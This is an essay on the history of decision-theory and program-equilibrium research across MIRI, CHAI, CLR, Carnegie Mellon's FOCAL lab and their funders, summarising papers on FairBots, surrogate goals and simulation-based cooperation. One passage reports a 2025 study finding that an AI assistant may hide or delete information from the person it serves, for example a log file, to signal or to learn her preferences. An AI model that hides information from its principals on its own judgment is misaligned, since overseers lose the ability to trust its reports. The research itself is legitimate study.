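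Critch brought a theorem he had written up at MIRI in February 2016. The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for a proof, but a real program has to stop. Suppose each of two FairBots checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem no longer applies directly, because its argument relies on proofs that other proofs exist, and these may exceed the limit. Critch solved this by treating k as a variable. Let S(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "both cooperate". Suppose a formal system can prove, for all large k, that S(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. As long as f grows fast enough, the system can then prove S(k) for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate, even if their code differs. They would still be too slow to use in practice, because the number of possible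 proofs grows exponentially with k.

The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of this work in 2019. By then Critch was at CHAI, which lists the paper among its publications. The idea had moved from MIRI into a university group and a peer-reviewed journal, but Critch had done the central work before he joined CHAI.

### Institutions that read each other's rules

At CHAI, Critch developed the subject further with Russell and Michael Dennis, a doctoral student there. Their 2022 paper, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studies players whose operating procedures are fully visible to each other, such as programs that can read each other's code or companies that can read each other's bylaws. They call the subject open-source game theory.

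One of their designs, the strict one, defects unless it finds a proof that the other side will cooperate, so it is a FairBot with a limit on its search. Another, the lenient one, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. With enough room to search, two strict institutions cooperate with each other and two lenient ones defect, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

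The strict pair cooperate for the same reason FairBots do. The lenient pair defect by the same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Each institution defects if it can prove that the other will, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both defect, and both find it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each then gets a payoff of 1.

A lenient institution does even worse against a strict one. The strict institution cooperates only if it can prove that the lenient one will, which means proving that the lenient one has no proof that the strict one will defect. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it lacks a proof of something. The lenient institution cannot prove that the strict one will defect, for the same reason. With unlimited time to search, neither finds a proof, so the lenient institution cooperates and gets 0, while the strict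 one defects and gets 3.

Critch and colleagues conclude that game theory is poorly equipped for such cases, since even the outcome of a single game can be hard to predict, and they list ten open problems. Their result is a useful warning against making automated agents trusting by default and assuming that two of them will cooperate. It is less informative about existing companies, which don't search for formal proofs about each other's bylaws. It also doesn't settle what a rational agent should do, because these institutions, like Tennenholtz's programs, only follow rules their designers chose.

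### Michael Dennis and the 2018 interns

Dennis attended MIRI's workshop on agent foundations on 25 and 26 March 2017. It was for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked much with MIRI, and he was the only one of the eleven participants whom MIRI listed at Berkeley. He had started his doctorate there the year before. The workshop may have interested him in the subject, or he may have gone because he was already interested. Before joining CHAI, he had worked on theoretical computer science.

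His best-known work is on what he calls unsupervised environment design. In a 2020 paper with Russell, Critch and four others, one AI system builds mazes and two others try to solve them. The builder's reward is the difference between the two solvers' scores. It earns nothing for an impossible maze, which both solvers fail, so it learns to build mazes that only one of them can solve so far. If training reaches an equilibrium, the weaker solver has learned to minimize its maximum regret, which is the furthest its score could fall below the best achievable in any maze.

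Minimizing regret is a standard rule for making choices without probabilities. CHAI's description of the work as having "deep connections to decision theory" is fair, but the connections are to a branch that statisticians developed in the middle of the twentieth century. The maze builder responds to the solvers' past performance, and no solver has to treat its choice as evidence about what someone has predicted. Dennis worked on related questions elsewhere, including in a 2021 paper with Johannes Treutlein, Caspar Oesterheld and Jakob Foerster on how separately trained agents can coordinate when they first meet. He finished his doctorate in 2023 and went to Google DeepMind.

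MIRI and CHAI also brought their summer interns together in Berkeley from 20 to 22 July 2018. MIRI lists five participants from CHAI, seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation. The stated purpose was to discuss "conceptual foundations and open problems in AI safety research". The list includes no paper or post from the meeting.

At least four of the five CHAI interns have papers in the centre's publication list. The papers cover subjects such as inferring people's preferences and limiting an agent's side effects, and judging by their titles, none is about decision theory. Linda Linsefors, from the MIRI group, did later work on Newcomb-like problems. ML Anthology's index of Caspar Oesterheld's publications lists a 2021 paper she wrote with him and two others on how reinforcement learning behaves in such problems. She had come to the workshop as a MIRI intern, so her work is not evidence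 that CHAI passed the subject on.

### Two papers with Vincent Conitzer's group

By 2021 CHAI researchers were also writing with Vincent Conitzer and his doctoral student Oesterheld. Scott Emmons, one of Russell's doctoral students, presented "For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima Are Global Nash Equilibria" at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 with Oesterheld, Critch, Conitzer and Russell. They asked what a team can rely on if all its members run the same program, share a goal and improve the program in small steps.

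Suppose two identical robots have to cover two rooms and cannot communicate. They score 1 if they pick different rooms and 0 otherwise. Each goes to the first room with probability p, so their average score is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. No small change to the shared program improves this. Emmons and his co-authors proved that when no small change to the shared program helps, no single member can improve the score by changing its own strategy, however large the change, so the joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

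The reason is that if one member of a team of n could gain by switching to a different strategy, all of them could switch with some tiny probability ε. The team would gain about nε times as much as that one member could, so the shared program was not the best one nearby. An ordinary learning method therefore gives programmers a strong guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover changes that members make together. For example, if one robot always takes the first room and the other always takes the second, they score 1. In many games, a shared strategy that involves randomness is unstable in this way.

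The paper comes closest to decision theory in the robots' situation, which resembles that of an agent facing its own copy. An agent using a logical decision theory would choose the best program for all the copies at once, while a causal reasoner would hold the other copies' choices fixed. Under the theorem, the causal reasoner never has a reason to deviate from the program the first agent chooses, because everyone has the same payoff. The theorem doesn't cover cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs differ and the two theories disagree.

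Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell returned to CHAI's own model in "Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games", a 2025 paper at the same conference. They allowed both the person and the AI assistant to see only part of the situation, and proved that an assistant that shares the person's goals must sometimes hide something from her, even if she reasons perfectly and the assistant could have the same effect on the world without hiding anything.

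This can happen because hiding something may convey information. For example, an assistant may know which of two programs is safe but be unable to tell the person directly. It can leave an unimportant log file where she will see it, or delete it. If they both understand that a missing file means "use the second program", deleting the file gives her more useful information than she loses.

This finding, that an assistant may need to hide information from the person it helps, seems to contradict a basic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a single rational agent worse off on average. Emmons and his co-authors show that a version of the theorem holds for the person and assistant together if interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy instead of one action at a time. They also found incentives to hide things from a person who reasons less well. If she considers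 only the immediate results of her choices, they may reveal what she wants when she has less information, so the assistant may hide something to learn her preferences. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants.

Another incentive comes from a standard model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when two options seem close in value. Suppose option X is better than option Y by either 2.5 or 5.5, with equal probability, and a person chooses X with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better than Y she expects X to be. If she knows only the average difference of 4, she gains 3.93 over Y on average. If the assistant tells her the true difference, she gains 3.89 on average, because she picks Y too often when the difference is 2.5.

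This paper is about decision theory in the ordinary sense of how to value information. In an example by Everitt, Leike and Hutter, evidential agents refuse a free look into Newcomb's opaque box because of the predictor. The assistant instead acts to send a message, ask a question or guard against a mistake, and CDT and EDT need not differ on any of these.

The co-authorship is firm evidence that the two groups worked together, but not that they met through decision theory. They had other links. In 2020, for example, Rachel Freedman published a paper with Conitzer on making a kidney exchange reflect human values, and wrote with Russell on assistance games.

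### How much of CHAI's work this was

CHAI's *Research* lists about 840 entries for the centre's publications from 2016 to 2023, including some duplicates. Judging by their titles, about twelve (1.4%) concern the questions in this history. Seven of these (0.8%) deal directly with Newcomb-like reasoning or with players who can predict or see through each other. The other five cover related topics, such as symmetric teams. Titles can mislead, and someone with a broader definition could reasonably double the count, but the share would still be below 3%.

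All seven of the closest papers involve one of three people. Critch wrote one alone and another with Dennis and Russell. Treutlein, who became a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote one on cooperation between distant agents who reason alike and co-wrote one with Oesterheld and Conitzer on cooperation between similar programs. The remaining three involve Joseph Halpern, the Cornell computer scientist who spoke at the 2015 Cambridge conference.

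One of Halpern's papers is about ratifiable acts, which an agent still considers best after deciding on them. The traveller in Damascus has trouble finding such an act. The other two are about "translucent" players, who think that others may notice if they change their minds. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma both intend to cooperate, and each thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect too. Her expected payoff is 2 if she cooperates and 3 − 2α if she switches, so cooperating is at least as good if α is one half or more. A causal reasoner can accept this, because her change of mind affects what the other player does. Halpern and Rafael Pass had presented the idea in 2013, three years before CHAI existed, so it can't have come from the centre or the Cambridge conference.

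CHAI itself arguably carried these questions into computer science. It gave Critch a university post, and Russell, one of the best-known people in AI, co-authored the paper on institutions. The centre lists the foundations of rational agency and multi-agent work among its main research areas, and its 2020 plans included both embedded agency and cooperation among AI systems. Emmons is perhaps the best individual example. He had no evident connection to MIRI and also published on reinforcement learning, but he wrote repeatedly with Oesterheld and Conitzer while he was Russell's student.

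The publication list fits better with the view that CHAI mostly employed people who already had these interests. Critch and Halpern brought their main ideas with them, and Treutlein was writing with Oesterheld by 2021. Russell is the only Berkeley professor who wrote any of the twelve papers. He is an author of three, two of which are versions of the work on symmetric teams. If the centre had been spreading the subject, more of its other faculty and students would probably have taken it up.

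Some people at CHAI also moved away from decision theory. Daniel Filan had contributed early on to the paper by Everitt, Leike and Hutter in Canberra, and in 2016 he co-wrote a paper with Everitt on when an agent would choose to rewrite its own goals. He then became Russell's doctoral student and worked mainly on finding structure inside neural networks. Nick Hay, who came from Berkeley to MIRI's June 2015 workshop on logical decision theory, later published with Russell on probabilistic programming languages. CHAI was clearly willing to host work on decision theory, and in Critch's case gave it an academic home it might not otherwise have found, but the subject's place there depended on a few individuals.

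### Where the people and the centre are now

Russell still leads CHAI, the best-known university group on AI safety, and in 2022 he became the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. CHAI lists Critch as a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time running the company Encultured AI. It lists Dennis at Google DeepMind and Filan as a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. These biographies are undated and some are old (Lombrozo's describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming), so they are weak evidence of what anyone is doing in 2026.

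The centre's interests had begun to shift by 2023. Its student researchers published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023, and four completed doctorates. In its *Progress Report* for that year, the centre called the release of ChatGPT a turning point and saw a chance to pay more attention to regulation. Among the staff researchers and research fellows in its biographies, only Critch lists open-source game theory as an interest.

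## Caspar Oesterheld's route from a foundation to a computer science doctorate

Caspar Oesterheld came to decision theory through neither CHAI nor MIRI, though he wrote papers with researchers from both. In 2017 he was working at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, a small EA organisation that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering. It renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. In 2018 he became a doctoral student in Vincent Conitzer's computer science group at Duke University, where he continued to work on much the same questions.

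### Decision theory at an organisation concerned with suffering

In *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, published on 22 June 2017, Oesterheld (2017) tried to collect and classify all the alternatives to CDT and EDT, including obscure and unpublished ones. He listed theories from philosophy journals alongside theories from LessWrong. LessWrong's *Decision Theory* page links to the list, though Oesterheld edited that page in October 2017 and may have added the link himself.

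The same year he published a long paper on cooperation with agents who are too far away ever to communicate with us. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who reason much as we do but want different things. Suppose each of two such civilisations can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. A causal reasoner produces the 1 unit, since her choice can't affect what the other civilisation does. An evidential reasoner considers how much more likely the other civilisation is to help if she does. If that increase in probability is d, then by helping she gives up 1 unit and gains 3d units in expectation, so she should help whenever d is more than one third.

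This would be a reason for people whose main aim is to prevent suffering to give some weight to other people's aims, and to expect some of those others to do the same. The weak point is d, which nobody knows how to estimate. Beckstead raised a similar difficulty in 2021 when he asked how similar two voters have to be.

CLR's other reason was conflict between AI systems. A system might threaten to destroy something its opponent cares about, and might carry out the threat if the opponent doesn't give in. Oesterheld told Daniel Filan, the former CHAI student, on Filan's podcast AXRP that his central case was two companies or governments building AI systems whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict. His example was a dispute between nuclear powers in which AI makes some of the decisions. He said existential risk was most of his motivation.

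Filan objected that if people learn to build AI that does what they want, they could ask it to solve such problems for them. Oesterheld agreed that this would work for well-defined tasks, such as finding better algorithms for computing equilibria, but he thought many of his own questions were too conceptual to hand over that way. He also argued that even skilled agents can end up in a bad equilibrium, where everyone responds perfectly to everyone else and the result is still terrible. Filan also suggested that powerful systems would talk and set up ways to enforce agreements. Oesterheld mostly accepted this, but pointed out that enforcement makes many agreements possible, some better for one side and some for the other, and the parties still have to settle on one.

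### What Conitzer was already working on

Conitzer had been at Duke since 2006 and was a professor of computer science, economics and, from 2015, philosophy. Much of his work was on computing good strategies in games, including games where one player commits to a strategy and the other sees the commitment before moving. Program equilibrium can be thought of as a version of this in which each player can see the other's commitment. From 2013 to 2017, he also edited a journal with Preston McAfee, who in 1984 was among the first to describe the program that cooperates with its exact copy, though this doesn't show that the two ever discussed it.

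Conitzer published three philosophy papers on or around the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2015, according to his CV. In the problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday and Tuesday and erases her memory of Monday in between. When she wakes, how probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half and "thirders" one third. In game theory terms, Beauty has imperfect recall, as does a program that someone runs twice without saving anything from the first run.

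Her decision theory matters too. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. If she always takes it, she loses $0.50 on average, because she loses twice on tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers only the present bet, values it at 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $2 = $0.50, and takes it. A halfer who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way at the other waking, so she counts a loss of $4 on tails and refuses.

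Some philosophers had concluded that halfers could avoid losing money by following EDT. Conitzer replied in "A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists" by constructing a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. It works against both halfers and thirders who follow EDT, provided they treat a choice as evidence about what they would do in similar but not identical situations.

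Three years before Oesterheld arrived, Conitzer was publishing on evidential decision theory and on agents who face the same choice more than once. His three-year, $400,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation for "Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence" began in September 2018, so he must have planned the project some time earlier. On his Oxford page, Conitzer describes Sleeping Beauty as part of the question of how to think about AI agents. His 2015 FLI project on moral judgement had no such connection, but it was only a small part of his work.

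### The move to Duke and Carnegie Mellon

Conitzer's CV lists Oesterheld as a doctoral student from 2018, working on "decision markets, program equilibrium, and other aspects of decision theory". When Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2022 to direct the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), Oesterheld moved with him and became the lab's assistant director. He stayed connected with CLR, where he mentored summer research fellows. It isn't clear which grant paid for his doctorate.

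One of their early joint papers, "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing" (2021), developed an idea that Tobias Baumann, who was associated with CLR, had proposed in 2018. He suggested giving an AI system a "surrogate goal", such as protecting some worthless object. If the system protects the object exactly as it protects what its owner cares about, an extortionist can gain just as much by threatening the object, and nobody suffers much if he carries out the threat.

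Oesterheld and Conitzer turned this into a general result about people who send representatives to play a game for them. Suppose two governments send AI systems to negotiate over territory. If one system demands the land and the other yields, the first side gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both yield, each side gets 1, and if both demand, they fight and each side loses 5. The governments could instruct their systems to replace every real attack with a bloodless one that loses each side only 1, and otherwise to treat the game as the same. If the systems then play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither government can end up worse off, and both are better off whenever they would have fought. This holds even if nobody can predict how the systems would have played.

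Filan asked whether this was a roundabout way to reach functional decision theory, since an agent that already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to should not need a surrogate goal. Oesterheld thought it might be, but said functional and updateless decision theory were not fully specified for situations with several agents, so it was unclear what they would recommend.

### Cooperation by simulation

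Oesterheld was the sole author of "Robust Program Equilibrium", which appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2019. It came out soon after he started at Duke, so he had probably begun it before he arrived. The paper gives a simple way around the problem of two programs that each wait for the other to finish.

Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what it does. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the payoffs are the same as earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. When two of these programs meet, the first has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the second, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates the first again. Eventually one of them cooperates without simulating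 the other, and every program further up the chain copies that, so both players cooperate and get 2. The chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 steps, including the original program.

An opponent that always defects receives cooperation 5% of the time, so it earns 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. An opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1.10 + 0.90q. This reaches its maximum of 2 when q is 1, so nobody gains by submitting a less cooperative program. A smaller ε reduces a defector's earnings but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, a defector earns 1.02 and the chain averages 100 steps.

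Oesterheld's program doesn't depend on how the opponent's code is written, unlike the program that checks for identical text. It also cooperates with programs that search for proofs. Suppose the opponent cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates anyway or copies the opponent's move. So both programs cooperate.

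Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, with outright cooperation as the first round and each simulation as a later round. Other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way, and they remain as exploitable as they were in the repeated game.

In a later interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan thought the paper's long chain of simulations was wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a program could recognise this kind of opponent and calculate the result without running the whole chain. Filan also disliked that the program, like FairBot, cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates.

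Oesterheld wasn't sure this was a mistake. Someone who knows the literature might choose at random between a program that always cooperates, a second that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, a third that tests for cooperation with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first may then lose the cooperation of the others. He admitted that many entries in a real tournament would be badly written, and that one should try to exploit those. Doing so in a principled way is hard because a program has to predict what its opponent would do if the program defected, even though it may not in fact defect. This is much like the problem of logical counterfactuals.

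### The 2025 result

With three players, the method may never finish, because each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more. With ε = 0.05, every run starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the number of simulations usually keeps growing, and the probability that they all finish is only about 5%.

Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this in "Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria", presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Cooper had also worked at CLR before joining Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon, but Cooper's route there is less well documented than Oesterheld's.

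All the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program stops if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to every simulation it starts. If the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03 and only the third number is below ε, the original program and its simulations continue, and the simulations they start in turn all stop. A program can also remove two numbers instead of one, to see what the others did "two rounds ago". This allows strategies that the 2019 method ruled out, such as defecting forever once anyone has defected.

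With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain essentially the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs that compare texts. The new programs can have different texts, but they must use the same source of random numbers in roughly the same way. If their values of ε differ slightly, they still stop, but they no longer correspond neatly to repeated games. They may also have to punish a player for using random numbers of her own.

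Without a shared list, the results are weaker. Suppose Alice's program defects 5% of the time, using private random numbers, and the other two players can deter her only by punishing her together. If each simulates her program once with separate random numbers, both catch her only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, regardless of whether she defects in the real game. Cooper and her co-authors worked out which outcomes are still possible in several such cases, but the conditions are complicated. They also showed that some other simulating programs can do better, because a single player who does all the simulating can run an opponent's program thousands of times.

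Oesterheld has mixed feelings about theorems of this kind. Game theorists often welcome them because they make cooperation possible, but the theorems also make a great many bad outcomes stable. At AAAI, a game theorist who came to the paper's poster found it strange that "robust" had no formal definition. Oesterheld acknowledges that the idea is only intuitive, even though the word is in the title of his 2019 paper.

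### Taking money from causal decision theorists

In his program equilibrium papers, Oesterheld asked, as Tennenholtz had, which program a person should submit. He told Filan that framing the question this way makes it less philosophical. He and his supervisor, Conitzer, argued directly about rational choice in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021).

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted which box, if any, the buyer would choose, and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whichever option he chooses.

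If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains the money. The box is then worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses $0.25 by paying $1 for it, and an evidential reasoner doesn't buy. A causal reasoner can't use this calculation, because his choice doesn't change what is in the boxes. He asks how likely each box is to be full regardless of what he does. At least one box must be full, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it.

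The second scenario turns this into a Dutch book. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer for $0.20. He isn't choosing a box yet, so he treats Tuesday's purchase like any other event the seller has probably predicted. He expects to buy and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He has lost money for certain, although he could have refused on both days and lost nothing.

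Conitzer had used a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists in 2015. Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski of MIRI had independently reached similar arguments, Armstrong in a nearly identical scenario posted on LessWrong and Demski in his work on *Dutch-Booking CDT*. One objection to Demski's argument was that it worked for cases like Death in Damascus but not for every case where CDT and EDT disagree. The box scenario has the same limit and also leaves a causal reasoner without a stable choice. Once he is inclined to buy the first box, he has reason to think it is empty and the second is full.

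The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed the paper on his blog. He had assumed that causal decision theorists should choose only ratifiable acts, which still look best once chosen. The seller's game has no such act. Schwarz thought that in such cases the agent should remain in a state of indecision that looks at least as good as any definite option.

This is a natural defense of CDT, but it doesn't obviously save the buyer's money. If he is evenly divided between the two boxes, each seems at least 50% likely to be full and is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he still prefers buying to walking away. The result then depends on how he finally picks one. If he tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, she will be right at most half the time and he will make a profit. If she can predict how his indecision ends, as the paper stipulates, he loses as before. She needs to be right more than two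 thirds of the time to make money, which is much more plausible if the buyer is a program whose code she has than if he is a wavering person.

### A theory for agents that can't work everything out

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer presented "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" in 2023. Like logical induction, the theory is for reasoners who can't work out everything that follows from their beliefs, but it replaces logical induction's traders with programs that recommend actions. Assuming that an agent can work everything out leads to contradictions when its environment contains a copy of it. Demski had worked on similar problems at MIRI.

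The agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent is rational in the new sense if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and can reject it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of what it promised.

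Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain $0.40 and a bet that pays $1 if some remote digit of π, which it has no time to calculate, is even. One hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts an average payoff of $0.50. Because this is more than $0.40, the agent has to test the hypothesis, and if about half the digits are even, the bet pays about that much on average. Eventually the agent takes the bet almost every time.

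Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy that receives the same inputs. One hypothesis is that defecting will earn 3. Whenever the agent tests it, the copy does too, so both defect and get 1, and the hypothesis fails. Another hypothesis is that cooperating will earn 2. When the agent tests this one, both cooperate and get 2, so it succeeds. The agent learns to cooperate with its copy without assuming anything about what its choice causes or is evidence of.

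Many standard learning methods evaluate a choice by its regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently if everyone else's moves stayed the same. Against a cooperating copy, defecting would then seem to earn 3 instead of 2, so these methods learn to defect. Oesterheld told Filan he found it unfortunate that so little learning theory supported cooperation between copies, and that this was part of why he developed the new theory. The agent doesn't cooperate with everybody, and Oesterheld and his co-authors proved that a wide range of outcomes is possible when different agents of this kind play each other.

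The trio's paper is clearly linked to MIRI through Demski, and less directly to CLR through the idea of cooperating with agents who reason alike. Oesterheld had already argued in 2018 that an agent that repeats whatever has worked well will tend to behave as EDT recommends.

Another 2023 paper, which he wrote with Johannes Treutlein, Conitzer and two others, moved the question to neural networks. Each player learns only how different the other player is and can't read its code. A player can cooperate with opponents that are similar enough and defect against the rest, which gives opponents a reason to become more similar. Ordinary training rarely produces this strategy, because it brings no advantage until the other player uses it too.

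The researchers therefore first trained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to do well against random opponents, then let pairs of networks adapt to each other. The networks remained partly cooperative, but less so than at the start. One probable reason is that many didn't reduce their cooperation enough when an opponent became slightly different, so the opponent could gain by defecting a little more. A more sophisticated method, in which each network tries to influence how the other learns, was unstable.

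### Which communities accepted the work

Several kinds of journal and conference published Oesterheld's papers, and no single discipline's reviewers account for them.

| Year | Paper | Published in | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Robust Program Equilibrium" | *Theory and Decision* | Economics and decision theory |
| 2020 | "Decision Scoring Rules" | WINE | Economics and computation |
| 2021 | "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" | *Philosophical Quarterly* | Philosophy |
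| 2021 | "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing" | AAMAS | Multi-agent systems |
| 2021 | "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" | NeurIPS | Machine learning |
| 2023 | "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" | TARK | Computer science, economics and philosophy |
| 2023 | "Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium" | NeurIPS | Machine learning |
| 2024 | "Imperfect-Recall Games" | IJCAI | AI |
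| 2025 | "Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria" | AAAI | AI |

ML Anthology lists 12 of Oesterheld's papers, including those with CHAI. Oxford University Press chose "Extracting Money" for its "Best of Philosophy" selection for 2021. Oesterheld and his co-authors also got work on Newcomb's problem accepted by machine learning reviewers, who had much less reason than philosophers to care about it.

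Oesterheld told Filan that he considers program equilibrium understudied, and that most game theorists find it an odd subject because people can't read each other's source code.

Conitzer already worked on game theory, was interested in Sleeping Beauty and had published an argument about EDT. Oesterheld brought several years of work on cooperation between similar agents, detailed knowledge of the forum literature and CLR's concern with threats. Their joint papers draw on both backgrounds. Conitzer might have turned to Newcomb-like problems without him, but the timing and subjects of the papers make Oesterheld's arrival a better explanation than any grant. This is stronger evidence that the questions were carried into academia than most cases from MIRI's workshops provide, because Oesterheld worked on the same questions before and after his move.

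### Redwood Research

Oesterheld was still a doctoral student when he and Filan discussed the 2025 paper. He has since completed his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he tries to improve AI models' conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions where nobody can check the answer and argument is the best way to make progress. He has done much of this work with Anthropic.

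Oesterheld's new subject is related to his earlier one. He had told Filan that the questions he cared about were too conceptual to hand over to an AI system, and he now works on making AI systems better at such questions. Decision theory is a convenient test because experts agree on some parts of it and have disagreed about others since 1969.

In December 2024, Oesterheld announced a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, which he had compiled with Cooper and others. Some questions have a correct answer that all sides accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, while others ask which choice is right. Among the language models tested, which are now old, those that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour EDT on the second. This may mean that better reasoning leads to EDT, but the more capable models could also have picked up the preference from their training.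 In November 2025, Oesterheld released a first version of a broader dataset on conceptual reasoning.

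## The Cooperative AI Foundation and the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

FOCAL, the laboratory that Conitzer went to Carnegie Mellon to direct, began with $3.5 million from two organisations. One was the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss foundation that renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures. The other was the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity to which CERR itself had promised $15 million a few months earlier.

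### The donor

CERR started in 2019 to improve the quality of life of future generations. *Polaris Ventures*, a user-edited reference entry on the EA Forum, lists CERR's fields as AI, decision theory, game theory, population ethics, peace and conflict studies, and research on which problems to prioritise. Open Philanthropy never gave decision theory as the purpose of its grants to MIRI or CHAI, so CERR was unusual in naming it.

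CERR received some of its advice from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where Oesterheld had worked. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* said that some of its staff would continue to advise the new foundation, and its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* counted this advice as a contribution to the growth of cooperative AI as a field. CLR's account is the best evidence that its interests affected where the money went, but it is a self-assessment, and advising a foundation is not the same as deciding on a particular grant.

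According to earlier versions of the EA Forum entry, CERR had about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, though most of its 2021 wealth was in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 it had about $200 million. The $15 million it promised CAIF in May 2021 was a third of what it had owned a few months before, but about 4% of what it owned by the end of that month.

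Some of this money came from tokens issued by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes the arrangement in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, its summary of a report by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the charity and was FTX's chief of staff, asked to take $562,000 of his salary in tokens at 5 cents each, a price FTX offered to early employees. At his request, FTX sent the 11.2 million tokens to the charity. They began trading at $1 a few weeks after the offer, and the charity made millions of dollars by selling some of them.

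Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told The Wall Street Journal that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. According to Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, published by Halperin's law firm, the tokens were Donnelly's unpaid wages and had never belonged to FTX. Neither account specifies how much of the foundation's later wealth came from the tokens.

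The foundation's interests now seem to be mostly practical. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists three aims: reducing existential risks from conflict, partly through cooperative AI; preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people; and improving the welfare of AI systems. It puts the foundation's 2025 grants at about $30 million and mentions early investments in Anthropic. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the foundation describes itself as a team of 14 that spends up to $100 million a year on grants and investments, including some for animal welfare. Neither description mentions decision theory, but both are short, so this is only a weak sign that the foundation has lost interest in it.

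### How CAIF began

Six researchers announced CAIF in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. Four of them (Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) had co-written a longer paper on open problems in cooperative AI in 2020, the same year that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, hosted the field's first workshop. So cooperative AI already had a following among machine learning researchers when CERR began to fund it on this scale.

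The Cooperative AI Foundation described its mission as supporting research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. It uses the term to mean the skills that help people, machines and organisations cooperate, but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out exactly what those skills are.

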